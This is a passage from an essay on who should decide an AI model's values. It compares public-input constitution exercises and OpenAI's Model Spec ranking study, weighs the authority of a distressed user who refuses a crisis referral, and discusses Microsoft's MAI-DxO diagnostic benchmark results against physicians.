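They call this group-aware consensus, and it makes the smaller group hard to outvote. One group was nearly twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.38. The lowest score of any statement in the constitution was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups would need just over 85% in each to reach that score.

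The cut-off was less principled than the formula. Huang and colleagues accepted statements in order of score until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. If that constitution had been shorter, statements would have needed more public agreement to be included.

The researchers next trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's, with no other differences between them. The two scored almost identically on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large on disability, which the public's constitution specifically mentioned. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harm. The paper labels the harm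 scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

These results show that a developer can use public input without making a model less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles.

#### Ranking replies

OpenAI asked its participants about specific replies instead of general principles. It chose prompts for which the ideal reply might be subjective, and generated three of the four replies to each prompt to represent different realistic opinions. An AI model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. If the 80% agreement refers to pairs of replies, where chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.6. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

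OpenAI used two methods to turn these disagreements into proposed changes. An AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants', and a researcher separately read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would value attention to indirect suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

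The public advised OpenAI, but internal reviewers then made the decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it says that changes to higher-priority parts of the Model Spec are less likely to succeed.

#### Majorities and trade-offs

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the collective constitution is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring formula addresses much of this objection, since a principle needed far more than a bare majority. But the formula protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as groups. People who have survived a suicide attempt might share a distinctive view of hotlines but be scattered across both groups, where other voters could easily outnumber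 them. Huang and colleagues themselves note that the people most affected by a harm are well placed to recognise it, so a developer might do better to ask former crisis patients than a representative sample.

A more serious problem is that neither exercise covered trade-offs between principles. Huang and colleagues' participants voted on each principle separately, which left unspecified what the model should do when principles conflict. OpenAI's participants judged individual replies without weighing one principle against another. A large majority might agree that an AI should keep people safe and also that it should respect their wishes. A and B could both accept those principles and still disagree about the distressed user.

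A future exercise could have clinicians estimate the effect of a referral and ask participants how large a reduction in risk would justify overriding a refusal. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes a related way to combine what it calls public will with expert intelligence. This division of work would answer the complaint that most of the public knows little about suicide, since participants would not have to predict anything. It would work only if they understood the numbers and had time to consider what a refusal might mean to the person making it.

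### The user

The user has the most direct claim to decide how much their own refusal counts, because their life is at stake. They have already said what they want, while a representative sample of adults can tell us only what most people would want.

One difficulty with deferring to the user is that a crisis can distort a person's judgment. Someone who refuses help tonight might be grateful next month that a clinician insisted. The model also can't verify that the user is an adult. And a user can't waive precautions that protect someone else, such as a child in the same house.

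These are good reasons to limit the user's authority but not to ignore the refusal. A user whose last call to a hotline went badly may be judging their options sensibly. A service could also let people state, while they are well, how they would want it to respond in a crisis. Some psychiatric patients already record such wishes in advance directives. If the developer trained the model on replies conditioned on those wishes, the model could take A's approach with one user and B's with another, depending on what each had chosen. The developer would still need a default for everyone who had not chosen, including most people who write to a chatbot for the first time in distress.

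### Where models outperform the experts

Experts lose part of their claim when a model predicts better than they do. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system or physician starts with a short case summary and requests more information from a "gatekeeper", which has the full record and makes up realistic results for tests the record lacks. A judge then scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the known answer, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

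*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with reference materials and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the comparison was with individual physicians. A team of specialists might have done better, and the simulation did not measure whether patients recovered. Even so, the gap is large enough to change how a developer should build a dataset of diagnoses. A physician's answers to cases like the hardest ones would be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and a model trained to imitate those answers would learn the errors too. The developer should keep the answers that match the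 confirmed diagnosis, whether a physician or a model wrote them.

Physicians can still contribute their expertise to such a system in other ways. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, says that Microsoft designed MAI-DxO with physicians. The test also depends on medical expertise, because physicians and laboratories had to establish each patient's correct diagnosis before anyone could score an answer.

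Even a diagnostic benchmark involves priorities. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the hard cases instead of 83%. SDBench estimates what medical tests cost, so a developer can calculate the cost of each additional correct diagnosis. Someone still has to decide how much that diagnosis is worth, and physicians, patients and insurers might reasonably disagree.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at a Boston hospital and compare its assessments with those of physicians. If the system is more accurate than individual physicians, it will be right in some of the cases where it disagrees with them. The researchers will need later test results or patients' outcomes to identify those cases.

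No comparable test exists for the distressed user, but if a future model could estimate r₀ and r₁ better than any clinician, A and B should use its figures, which would end any dispute between them about what a referral achieves. The model would have no similar claim to set R/H, because there is no confirmed answer against which a judge could score its choice. McGrath's problem of identifying a moral expert therefore applies to models as much as to people. If the developer asked the model how much weight to give a refusal, the answer would largely reflect its earlier training, including whichever clinicians, reviewers or company rules had shaped the previous dataset.
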